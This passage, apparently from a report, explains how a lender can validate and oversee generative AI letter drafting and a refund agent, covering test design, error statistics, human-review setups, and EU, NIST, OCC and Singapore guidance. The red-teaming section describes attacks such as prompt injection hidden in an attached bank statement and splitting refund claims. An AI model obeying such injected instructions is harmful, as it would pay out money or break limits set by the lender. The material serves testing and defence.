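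Both depend on effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people who can get things changed. The Federal Reserve and its partners want challengers to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and standing in the organisation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the requirements in the 2011 guidance slightly differently, as competence, incentive and influence, and argues that challenge loses its value if any of them is missing. Incentive is a more demanding requirement than independence, because a validator whose bonus depends on clearing a queue of models may be fully independent of the head of lending and still have little reason to look for faults.

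### What changes with a licensed language model

A bank that buys a model may never receive its code, data or methodology. The Federal Reserve accepts this but still expects the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. For a large language model, much of this information is unavailable. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of such a huge body of training data. All seven work at the American bank Wells Fargo but wrote in their own names.

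Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest reviewing what others have published about the model, then examining everything the bank chose for itself. For use B, this includes the prompt, the settings for the random draw and the fee schedule that software inserts. The validator can ask what happens when a customer's message is so long that the schedule no longer fits in the model's input. They also want banks to try a simpler method and show that the generative model is worth its extra complexity. The lender did some of this when it moved 6,000 of its 10,000 monthly replies to standard letters.

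Outcomes analysis changes more because no later loan default shows which letters were wrong. People have to grade the letters, so the results also depend on how reliable the graders are. Complaints and corrected bills reveal some mistakes, but only those that customers notice.

The supplier has the expertise to challenge the model effectively, but it wants the sale. The lender's risk staff don't have that conflict of interest, but they can't see inside the model and may not know what a harmful letter looks like. A complaints handler does know, so one belongs on the team. Influence is the hardest part of effective challenge to obtain, because a small lender can't make a supplier retrain its model. It can refuse the model, narrow its use or negotiate. The National Law Review reports that the OCC encourages banks to consider whether they have sufficient rights to test and restrict suppliers'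 systems. The lender should settle these rights before it signs, because a contract that forbade heavy automated querying would rule out much of the testing it needs.

### Why exam scores transfer poorly

Suppliers publish their models' scores on public tests, but these scores may not be suitable evidence for validation. NIST warned in 2024 that passing an exam designed for people, such as a professional licensing exam, doesn't guarantee that a model is reliable in that profession.

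The model may have seen the benchmark questions during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores reflect memorised questions and answers, real generalisation and reliance on surface patterns. Memorisation won't help the model with the lender's letters, because nobody has published the lender's customers' messages.

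A benchmark can also measure the wrong skill. *TRUEBench* (2025) tested 31 models on requests to a workplace assistant. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.3 on MMLU-Pro, an established academic test, but 67.3 on the assistant tasks. Changes in rank are better evidence than this drop in score, because one test may be harder or more strictly marked. Gemini 1.5 Pro came 16th on MMLU-Pro and 9th on the assistant tasks, so a buyer who relied on the academic ranking would have passed over it. Both models are now old, and TRUEBench is also a benchmark rather than a record of people at work.

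*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to provide reliable practical benefits. These cases can show that the gap exists, but not how often a new deployer should expect it, and none of the three fields is much like answering letters about fees. The paper's explanation is that people adopt a score because it is easy to measure, then treat it as a measure of something more complicated, such as whether staff make better decisions, without checking that the two are correlated. That explanation is plausible for a lender too.

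Benchmarks are still useful for drawing up a shortlist. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reran a test of office tasks, such as updating customer records and scheduling meetings, on 24 models released between 2023 and 2026. The rate of completed tasks had roughly doubled since 2024. A lender choosing among ten models can reasonably use such results to rule out the weakest, then run its own tests on the remaining two or three.

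### Building a test from the lender's own letters

The lender first draws 500 messages at random from those customers sent last year, leaving out any that would now get a standard letter. The team that writes the prompt gets 200 of them to practise on, and the validator keeps the other 300 hidden. If the team saw all 500, it could adjust the prompt until the replies to those messages were right without improving the replies to anyone else. The Federal Reserve lists the same precaution for ordinary models as out-of-sample testing. It also lists out-of-time testing, which here would mean adding messages from a later period than the practice ones.

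A random sample contains few rare cases. If one message in 200 mentions serious hardship, a sample of 300 will include one or two. The lender therefore adds the 100 hardship messages that its assessment called for and reports their results separately, because a combined average would not accurately describe either group. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using software to group similar texts and then sampling from every group, which can reveal topics that nobody thought to list.

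Next, somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. For each message, listing the facts a reply must contain and the statements it must not make works better than writing one ideal letter, because many different letters would do. A reply about a late-payment fee must give the amount and due date, and must not promise to waive the fee. A second person should check these lists. *WorkBench Revisited* had to correct errors in the original test's scoring, prompts and answer key before it could compare models fairly.

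Graders then need more than "right" and "wrong". *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks for counting wrong answers while ignoring how wrong they are, which matters a great deal in real use. The lender could use three levels:

| Level | Definition | Example | Limit in 300 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Could cost the customer money, misstate their rights or miss someone who needs help | Wrong fee; invented waiver; reply that ignores a death | None |
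| Moderate | The customer would have to write again | Correct fee, but no due date | 15 |
| Minor | Poor style, with no effect on what the customer does | Stiff or repetitive wording | None set; record only |

The serious level includes false statements about fees, rates, account status and policies, the four subjects the OCC flags, according to Legal 500. Two people should grade the same 50 letters separately before they divide the rest. If they often disagree about the level, the guide is unclear. Software can do some of the grading, as long as people check a sample of its grades.

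Grading some old letters written by staff as well, without telling the graders which are which, would show whether the lender is holding the model to a standard that its own staff have never met. If employees make a serious mistake in 2% of letters, a model that makes one in 1% may be an improvement.

A generative model can answer the same message differently each time, so the validator runs each message more than once. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of whether models can operate particle-physics software, one model's score ranged from 13 to 16 out of 28 tasks over five repeat runs. If the pass mark had been 15, the result would have depended on which run the tester looked at.

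Suppose the lender produces five letters for each message and counts the message as failed if any of them contains a serious error. An error that appears in one letter in ten has a 41% chance of showing up at least once in five. The graders would then have 1,500 letters to read, which would take 100 hours at four minutes each. That is a good reason to reserve such tests for the higher risk tiers.

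### Attacks and field trials

Adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, is the search for inputs that produce harmful results. It shows what happens when somebody tries to make the system fail, which testing with ordinary messages doesn't. A mild version is to take a message the model handles well, add misspellings or swap in synonyms, and see whether the meaning of the answer changes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend this, and also suggest changing the order of the documents the model receives.

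Attacks on the refund agent, use C, should be more aggressive. A tester could claim that an employee has already agreed to the refund, or split a $120 claim into three of $40. She could also hide an instruction to the model in an attached bank statement, which is called prompt injection. NIST describes red teams made up of specialists, ordinary users or both, as well as teams that combine people with generative models. A fraud investigator will think of tricks that a random customer wouldn't, though a large group of ordinary users may find failures that no expert would look for.

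These attacks reveal weaknesses to fix, but their success rate doesn't predict how often refunds will go wrong. If 5 of 200 attacks work, the share of real refunds that go wrong could still differ from 2.5%, because the testers chose the attacks and most customers aren't attacking. NIST therefore advises organisations to analyse red-team findings further before basing decisions on them.

A field trial covers how people use the output, which both kinds of test leave out. NIST describes field testing as a structured way to simulate the conditions of deployment, and says a trial with many users can help estimate how likely a harm is. For use B, ten employees might answer real messages with the tool for two weeks, at their normal pace, while a second person reads every letter before it goes out. The lender might learn that staff always delete the model's opening paragraph, or paste in account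 notes that the prompt wasn't designed to handle.

NIST (2025) combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in ARIA 0.1, a pilot it called the first of its kind. The pilot recorded both expert judgements and the testers' own impressions. The combination is sensible, but organisations adopting it don't yet have a long record of trials that correctly predicted what happened after launch.

### What 300 clean letters prove

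The 1% limit that the lender drew earlier from 300 clean letters comes from what statisticians call the rule of three: after a large number *n* of independent tests without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that one reply is free of them is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 are is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The validator looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would become a 5% fluke:

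(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1%

That rate still allows about 100 serious errors a month in the lender's original 10,000 letters, or about 40 in the 4,000 that remain after the assessment. The true number may well be much lower, but the test can't show that.

If graders find one serious error in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or 160 letters in 10,000. The bound also holds only if graders notice every error. If they miss one in five, a test with no recorded errors supports a bound of 1.25%.

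The requirement that tests be independent is the one most likely to cause problems. The validator could get 300 letters by running 60 messages five times each, but if the model repeats its mistakes on each run, she has effectively done only 60 tests, and the bound is 5%. She can use repeated runs to measure how much the answers vary, but she needs different messages to learn how the model handles the range of customer questions.

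A rule that allows no serious errors can also reject a good tool. A tool that makes one such error per 1,000 letters has a 26% chance of making at least one in 300. Its owner will then want another try, which may be justified. But if the lender allows five tries, each with 300 new messages, a tool with a 1% error rate has a 22% chance of passing at least once. The approval file should therefore list every attempt, including the failures.

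### When real letters differ from the test

The rule of three applies only if the test messages resemble the real ones. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 customers write in a second language and the test included none of them. The 300 clean replies limit serious errors to about 90 among the other 9,000 customers, but set no limit for the remaining 1,000. If the model misread a fifth of the messages from those 1,000, it would add 200 serious errors to a total the lender believed couldn't exceed 100.

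Including only a few messages from second-language customers reveals little about the error rate for that group. Thirty clean replies give an upper bound of about 10%, or 100 faulty letters out of the group's 1,000. To lower the bound to 1%, the validator needs 300 clean replies for that group, and another 300 for every other group about which she wants to make the same claim.

The lender could easily have made the less obvious mistake of drawing the validator's 300 test messages from all 10,000 enquiries. After its impact assessment, it used standard letters for the 6,000 simplest enquiries and left the 4,000 awkward ones to the model, so only about 120 of those 300 messages would have been of the kind the model now answers. The upper bound on the serious error rate for that kind would be 2.5%, or 100 serious errors a month, the same number as before even though the model writes fewer than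 half as many letters.

Launching the tool can also change the messages customers send, and a sample of old messages cannot include those changes. Customers who used to wait three days for a reply may write more often and more casually once they get one in an hour.

### Approval with limits

These tests usually lead to changes or limits on use rather than a plain yes or no. If the model drafted replies to 6 of the 100 hardship messages that it should have passed to staff, the lender could use ordinary software to send staff any message that mentions a death or a lost job, then repeat the test with new examples. If the model did badly only on messages from customers writing in a second language, staff could answer those and use the tool for the rest.

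Bhattacharyya and colleagues list controls that can put such limits into practice, including restricting access to trained users, software that locks the model to one approved task, ready-made prompts, and filters on inputs and outputs. They also advise validators to check that the live system gives the same results as the one they tested. An approval should name the model version, prompt, settings and fee schedule to which it applies, because the test results are evidence only about that combination.

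Steptoe reports that the OCC doubts a single validation is enough. The doubt concerns two separate problems, varying outputs and changing systems. The lender can deal with varying outputs in a single round of testing by running each message several times. But testing in March does not cover a model that the supplier replaces in May, or a sentence that an employee adds to the prompt in June. The lender should keep its hidden messages so that it can test again after such changes.

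According to the National Law Review, the OCC also encourages tests for confabulation, hostile inputs and inconsistent responses to similar prompts. The framework doesn't specify how many tests are enough. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes only that higher-risk uses may warrant more rigorous testing and tighter limits on autonomy.

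### Test first, or start under supervision

Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a reason such as an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and decide on controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. The lender faces the same choice with its letters, although the guidance doesn't cover them.

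There is a reasonable argument that early use should be normal for generative tools. Laboratory tests don't include the messages customers will send once the tool is in use, and NIST acknowledges that current testing methods may not carry over well to real conditions. Thorough testing is also slow, and the lender's customers keep waiting three days for a reply while it goes on. If testing takes three months and the supplier then replaces the model at two weeks' notice, the lender will have tested a model it can no longer use.

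Supervised use is only as safe as the supervision. If staff approve drafts without reading them, the lender is testing the tool on its customers, and it won't collect good data because staff can't record errors they don't notice. Early use is also hard to reverse. After two months the team is used to the tool and the backlog has gone, so a validator who recommends switching it off is asking the head of lending to accept the backlog again. The validator therefore has the most influence before launch. Most owners consider their own project urgent, so an exception for urgent needs could soon cover every project.

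The better choice depends mostly on whether a person can stop a bad output before it does harm. For use B, it seems reasonable to run the 300-message test, fix what it reveals, and then start with perhaps 200 letters a week, with a second reader for each, while the slower work continues. The permission should have an end date, after which the tool stops unless the validator has finished. This gives the owner a reason to help her finish on time.

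The refund agent pays out money before anyone reviews the decision, so it shouldn't start on the same terms. The lender can instead run it in shadow mode, in which the agent receives real requests and records what it would have paid, while staff make the decisions. At 2,000 requests a month, one month without serious errors would put the upper bound on the serious error rate at 0.15%, or about three a month. Shadow mode provides most of the realism of early use without the losses, but the agent saves no work during that month.

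Shadow mode doesn't test whether customers can learn which stories persuade the agent to pay, because they never see its decisions. The lender will find that out only when the agent controls real money, which is a good reason to begin with refunds of no more than $10 and a low monthly total.

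## Dividing work between people and the model

Limiting the refund agent to payments of at most $10 at first limits the cost of one mistake. The lender still has to decide whether a person checks each payment and, if so, whether before or after the money is sent. It has to make the same decision about its letters. A human-AI configuration can fail even when the model has passed its tests, for example because reviewers have too little time to read what they approve.

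### Five configurations

The table lists five configurations in order of how much the model does alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses the original volume of 10,000 letters a month, before the lender moved 6,000 to standard replies. It assumes eight minutes to write a letter, one to consider the model's comments, two to check a draft and five to deal with a flagged one.

| Configuration | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change | When an error takes effect | Staff time a month |
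|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes and the model comments | The customer's message, her own letter and the comments | Everything | When she sends the letter | 1,500 hours |
| The model drafts and a person approves each item | The message and every draft | Any draft | After she approves it | 333 hours |
| People handle only flagged cases | 2,000 drafts that software marks as doubtful | Those 2,000 | At once, for the other 8,000 | 167 hours |
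| People check a sample | 500 random drafts | Those 500, and the prompt if she finds a pattern | At once, for the other 9,500 | 17 hours |
| The model acts and people audit later | Records of 300 finished letters | Nothing already sent, though she can order corrections | At once, for all of them | 10 hours, plus repairs |

When a person writes a draft and the model comments on it, a bad comment does harm only if she acts on it. She also forms her own view of the case before seeing the comments. This arrangement suits decisions such as refusing a loan, where the lender wants an independent judgement and can afford one.

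A person who approves a model's drafts starts from the model's account of the case. She can quickly check a fee against the schedule, but she has to go back to the customer's message to notice that a letter ignores a death the customer mentioned. *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, a commentary on NIST's guidance, warns that a reviewer may appear to make a decision that the system has already shaped by framing the issue or ranking the options.

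One remedy is to add an earlier check. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a system at Bank of Singapore that reads clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff review the work after the system has assessed the documents, and again before anyone relies on the memo. Without the first review, a misread income figure could end up in a fluent memo, where it would be harder to spot.

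Having people review only flagged cases works if the flags are reliable. Flags can come from ordinary software, which can pick out any message containing the word "funeral", or from a second model that criticises the first one's draft. IMDA describes a product from Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, that answers security questionnaires and uses a second model to check whether the evidence supports each answer. If an answer fails the check three times, the system stops the run. Flags based on the model's own confidence are less reliable because made-up answers often look as confident as correct ones.

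Checking a random sample is mainly useful for finding faults that affect many letters. If a new version of the model garbles half the fees, the 25 letters that staff read on the first day will almost certainly include some of the errors. But a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 letters may not turn up for months. Sampling also gives an individual customer little protection, since 95 letters in 100 go out unread.

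Later audits are the cheapest option and suit work that is easy to correct, but they depend on the lender keeping a record of every letter.

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula estimates how many errors reach customers:

errors that get through = volume × error rate × (1 − share caught)

If the model drafts 10,000 letters a month and gets 4% wrong, there are 400 wrong drafts to find. If staff catch 70% of them, 120 wrong letters go out. Reading all 10,000 at two minutes each takes about 333 hours a month, the work of a little over two full-time employees.

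Suppose the supplier then releases a model that gets only 1% of letters wrong, and reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, read less carefully and catch only 40% of the wrong letters. Then 60 wrong letters go out (10,000 × 1% × 60%). Customers receive fewer wrong letters even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. But in the same 333 hours, reviewers now catch 40 wrong letters instead of 280, so catching each one takes more than eight hours of reading, up from about 70 minutes.

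The better model without any review would let through 100 wrong letters, fewer than the older model would with every letter reviewed. This is a good reason to spend money on the model or the prompt before adding reviewers. It doesn't show that the lender can drop review, because the 1% error rate comes from past tests and could change with the supplier's next version.

The share caught depends on two things, which the lender should estimate separately:

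share caught = share of errors that reach a reviewer × share that the reviewer corrects

When staff approve every letter, a reviewer sees every error, so the 70% catch rate depends only on how well she reads. When staff check a 5% sample, they catch 3.5% of the errors (5% × 70%), and about 386 of the 400 wrong letters go out. When staff audit the letters later, all 400 take effect before anyone checks them. The 70% and 40% are assumptions, and the lender would need to test its own reviewers to replace them.

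### What an error costs, and whether anyone can undo it

A count of errors treats a small overcharge and a ruined customer alike. To include severity, the lender can compare the cost of reading one item with the harm it expects the reading to prevent. Review pays for itself when

error rate × share caught × harm per error > cost of reading one item

At $30 an hour, two minutes of reading costs $1. With the older model and careful reviewers, the chance that a review catches an error is 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028, so review is worthwhile if the average error does more than about $36 of harm. With the better model and less careful reviewers, the chance falls to 0.004, and the average error would have to do more than $250 of harm.

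In the lender's impact assessment, the average wrong fee cost $30, below both thresholds, while failing to help a customer in hardship cost $400, above both. A false statement about a fee may break consumer law, so the lender can't ignore wrong fees, however much they cost to find. But it has good reason to look for a cheaper way to find them. Ordinary software can compare every dollar amount in a letter with the fee schedule for almost nothing, leaving people to look for the errors that software can't recognise.

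The average catch rate can also hide how often reviewers miss the worst errors. Suppose that 390 of the 400 wrong drafts misstate a fee and ten overlook hardship. Reviewers who mainly check figures might catch 72% of the wrong fees and 20% of the overlooked hardship. About 117 wrong letters would then go out, close to the 120 in the earlier example. The 109 with wrong fees would do about $3,300 of harm, and the eight that overlook hardship would do $3,200. Catching four more cases of overlooked hardship would prevent more harm than catching 50 more wrong fees.

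Reversibility mostly affects when the lender should check a letter. The more harm a later correction can undo, the less the lender gains by checking before sending. If a letter sent on Monday states the wrong fee and the lender corrects it on Wednesday, before the customer has paid, the harm is small and an audit soon after sending may be enough. If a letter congratulates a widow on closing her husband's account, no correction will help much.

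| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Audit later: notes of a meeting about parking | Check a sample and cap the total: refunds of up to $10 |
| **Serious harm** | Check flagged cases and offer a fast way to complain: temporary blocks on cards | A person approves or does each one: closing an account |

Volume can move a use from one row to another, since a thousand $10 mistakes together are no longer minor. A mistake is also easy to reverse only if somebody notices it. A customer will call within the hour if their card stops working, but probably won't call about a mistaken refund.

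The lender can sometimes make an action easier to undo instead of adding a reviewer. If it holds each refund until the next morning, staff have several hours to cancel a bad one and can spot a sudden jump in refunds before the money has gone. Most customers would probably accept waiting a day longer for small sums.

### What reviewers need under European law

The EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. High-risk systems would include the lender's loan score but not its fee letters. The strength of the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A supplier can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

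Article 14 then lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

These requirements don't oblige a person to approve every output. Depending on the risk, it might be enough for someone to watch the system and be able to stop it. The requirement on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns awareness, and employees can complete training on over-reliance and still approve everything.

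The law is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some police, border and asylum uses. In theory, a second reader would also help with the lender's letters. If each reader independently caught 70% of errors, 9% would get past both, leaving 36 wrong letters instead of 120. The second reading would take another 333 hours a month. The benefit would be smaller if both readers tended to miss the same errors, or if the second could see that the first had approved the letter.

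Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, explains that deployers must designate overseers with competence, training and authority, and calls a stop button only the minimum. The supplier therefore has to make oversight possible, and the deployer has to find someone able to do it. This division works well for a product with one purpose but less well for a general model, whose supplier may not know that a lender has started using it to assess borrowers. The Act would then treat the lender as the provider of a high-risk system, so the lender would have to design the controls itself.

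### American guidance on oversight

NIST covers the same subject under GOVERN 3.2, the part of its framework about roles in human-AI configurations. For generative AI, NIST suggests five actions:

- strengthen oversight with independent evaluations in proportion to the risk;
- consider changing people's roles over the life of a large or complex system, including who tests it, moderates its content and responds to incidents;
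- define acceptable uses, including the kinds of request an application should refuse;
- give users a way to report problems, with clear instructions and any means of recourse;
- use threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack or misuse the system.

None of the five specifies when a person must approve an output or how long she should have to read it. They mostly help the reviewer by reducing what she has to review or by finding what she missed. If the model refuses to discuss loan applications, for instance, she has fewer difficult letters to judge. A complaints route lets customers report errors she missed, though only those they recognise.

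The OCC's framework for bank examiners comes closer to describing a good reviewer. Steptoe summarise its test for higher-consequence uses as whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Greenberg Traurig add expertise and capacity, and say a reviewer may need to be able to reject, modify, pause or halt an action. The lender can check use B against these conditions.

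The reviewer doesn't meet the information part of the test if she sees the draft without the customer's message or the current fee schedule. She lacks authority if she may correct spelling but needs her manager's permission to reject a letter, or if the lender scores her on how many she clears. Her practical ability to review depends largely on time. If the lender gives all 10,000 letters to one employee with 150 working hours a month, she has 54 seconds for each. She would formally have the final say on every letter, but at two minutes each she could properly read fewer than half.

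The OCC also distinguishes a human in the loop, who acts before the system does, from a human on the loop, who watches it work and can step in. An employee who approves every letter is in the loop. An employee who watches refunds on a screen is on the loop only if she has time to act. If the agent pays within a second, she sees a mistake too late to stop it and can only prevent the next one. A limit on refunds per hour, or the overnight hold, gives her time to step in. An audit a month later is neither kind of oversight, because the action is already complete.

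### Permissions and approvals for agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, so approving each one soon becomes impractical. Of these texts, Singapore's framework gives the most detail on what to do instead. It dates from 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

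IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how much it can decide for itself). The lender's refund agent has a small action-space but a lot of autonomy. An agent that can use a web browser like a person has a huge action-space, even if an employee approves every click. An organisation can reduce either, but the advantage of reducing the action-space is that it doesn't rely on anyone paying attention.

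IMDA recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. Permissions should normally expire, and the agent shouldn't be able to pass them to another agent. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. If a junior employee at the lender may refund up to $25, an agent working for her shouldn't be able to refund $50.

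IMDA also prefers limits that software enforces to limits written in a prompt. The refund agent's prompt could include the instruction "never change account details", but a customer's message might cause the model to ignore it. If the agent's login doesn't have permission to change account details, the agent can't change them, whatever the message says. Where an organisation has to rely on a weaker limit, IMDA suggests more monitoring or human review to catch failures.

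Within those limits, IMDA recommends human approval at significant points, such as:

- high-stakes actions, including edits to sensitive data and anything that may create legal liability;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as an attempt to open a database unrelated to the task;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum price for purchases.

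Taken literally, the second item would require approval for every refund. IMDA's own scale of human involvement is more flexible, with four levels that run from least to most autonomy for the agent. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and a person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though people may audit its work. A small refund could reasonably fall under the third level if the lender also capped the total.

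Dayos, a business software company, divides work on its own IT help desk between people and an AI agent. It scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

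This division is sensible, but the published case is weak evidence that it works. Dayos built the product, and the case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates. Its third criterion also needs care. If nobody can realistically review a serious and irreversible action, the organisation should bar the agent from taking it rather than let it act without review.

Approval can also cover a set of limits rather than a single action. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources signs a digital authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. If the limits are tight, setting them carefully once a month may be more effective than rushing through hundreds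 of separate approvals. However, an incorrect salary that falls within the limits would still go through.

### How to ask for approval

IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, instead of showing people long logs. For the refund agent, a useful request might be: "Refund a $35 late fee charged on 12 March. The customer has had one other refund this year." The reviewer should also be able to open the original message, since the agent could have misread it.

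The reviewer's response can also take different forms. A choice between approving and rejecting is enough for access to a database. For a plan with many steps, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan before the agent starts, and for high-risk actions it suggests asking for a written reason. This is partly meant to make reviewers put in effort, but those who have to write 50 reasons a day will soon paste in the same sentence each time.

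How long an approval lasts matters as much as how the person gives it. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, reading a file needs no approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can become permanent for that project or command. Lasting permissions save programmers from repeatedly approving the same harmless action, but they also cover future actions that the programmer hasn't seen. CodeBuddy can therefore ask again if a familiar command appears with something suspicious added.

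CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. This helps people who couldn't read the command, but they are then approving the explanation, not the command. If the system wrongly describes a command as read-only, their approval provides no protection. Actions that are hard to undo should be reviewed by someone who can understand them directly. IMDA makes a similar point about people who generate software without the engineering knowledge to judge it.

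An approval system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if supervisors are unreachable or if the agent tries something no approval policy covers. For example, a $35 refund requested at 3 a.m. should wait for staff rather than go through after ten minutes without a reply.

Once the first trial at $10 has gone well, the lender could apply these ideas in a fairly simple way. If 1,400 of its 2,000 monthly refund requests are for $10 or less, the agent would pay those from a fixed monthly allowance, and a person would approve each of the other 600. At three minutes each, the approvals would take 30 hours a month. A customer might split a $40 claim into four $10 claims to avoid human approval, but the purpose statement already sends cases to staff after two refunds in a year. If software enforces that rule, the customer could get at most $20 this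 way without human approval.

### Approve everything, or choose what to check

Approving every item has advantages. A reviewer can notice a problem that no rule covers, such as a letter that is accurate but cruel. Each letter also has a named person responsible for it, whose corrections show the lender what the model gets wrong. Selective review loses some of these advantages because its designers have to guess where the errors will be.

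The first objection to having people approve everything is scale. IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical, and Greenberg Traurig report the OCC's concern that high volumes of approvals may undermine oversight. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the same problem in software engineering, where AI can produce code faster than people can review it. A company that insists on approving everything may then have to either let the queue grow or review faster and less well.

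Formal approval can also give false comfort. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking at it. The lender's managers would make that mistake if they treated a signature on each letter as proof that the letter was right.

Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and government. They propose that the authority an organisation gives to AI should match the oversight and other safeguards around it. Too much authority creates risk and too little creates needless friction, so more autonomy isn't necessarily progress. This is a hypothesis for others to test, and it comes from interviews about software engineering, but it fits the lender's situation, where the same level of review would be excessive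 for parking notes and inadequate for closing accounts.

Suppose software flags 2,000 of the 10,000 letters, including 280 of the 400 wrong ones. If staff review only the flagged letters, for five minutes each instead of two, they might correct 90% of those errors, or 252. That leaves 148 wrong letters after 167 hours of work, compared with 120 after 333 hours when staff approve every letter. Many organisations would accept 28 more errors to halve the work, and could use the 166 hours saved to improve the flagging.

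If the flags include only 160 of the wrong letters, staff correct 144 and 256 go out. To match full approval, the flags would have to include about 78% of the errors (0.7 ÷ 0.9). Whether selective review is worthwhile therefore depends on what share of the errors the flags include, which a lender can't learn by looking only at flagged letters.

It can find out by also reading a random sample of the letters the software didn't flag. In the better case, 120 errors remain among the 8,000 unflagged letters, so a sample of 300 should contain four or five. In the worse case, it should contain nine. One month's sample could be misleading, but several months' results would distinguish the two cases fairly well. Reading the samples would take ten hours a month.

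Organisations should be more careful with the signs IMDA suggests for detecting rubber-stamping, such as a low override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change). If the lender's staff change 0.4% of letters, they could be catching every error from a model that is wrong 0.4% of the time, 40% of the errors from one that is wrong 1% of the time, or 10% from one that is wrong 4% of the time. Very short response times are a little more informative, since nobody can compare a letter with a customer's message in three seconds. To find out how many errors staff miss, the lender needs a second person to recheck some approved letters.

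Staff should probably approve every fee letter at first, and the lender can use their corrections to design the flags. It could run the flags for a month or two while staff still read everything, and count how many of the known errors the flags catch. If the flags do well, staff can concentrate on the flagged letters and a random sample of the rest. Letters about hardship should stay with staff throughout, because a later correction helps the customer so little. If the supplier replaces the model, the lender should go back to approving every letter until it knows the flags still work, since the new model may make different mistakes.

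## How well people catch errors in generated work

The lender's plan depends on how many wrong drafts its staff catch, and the 70% in the earlier examples was an assumption. Researchers have measured how often people catch errors, mostly with doctors and programmers. The results vary too much between settings for the lender to use their figures, but they show what makes review fail.

### Findings up to 2024

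In 2022 the scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can buy a poor tool, assign an official to check it, and blame the official when the tool fails. Green wanted agencies to show that their oversight worked before they used a tool.

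In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business problems to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who had it worked faster and produced better answers. The researchers also designed one problem that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. About 84% of the consultants without the model solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

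In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and the combination did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. This comparison is demanding, because a team can do better than an unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone. But it's the right one for a lender that pays people to improve on a model's output.

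### Doctors who received wrong advice

The clearest way to test whether people catch errors is to give two groups the same cases and plant mistakes in one group's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave average scores of 84.9% to doctors with sound advice and 73.3% to those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

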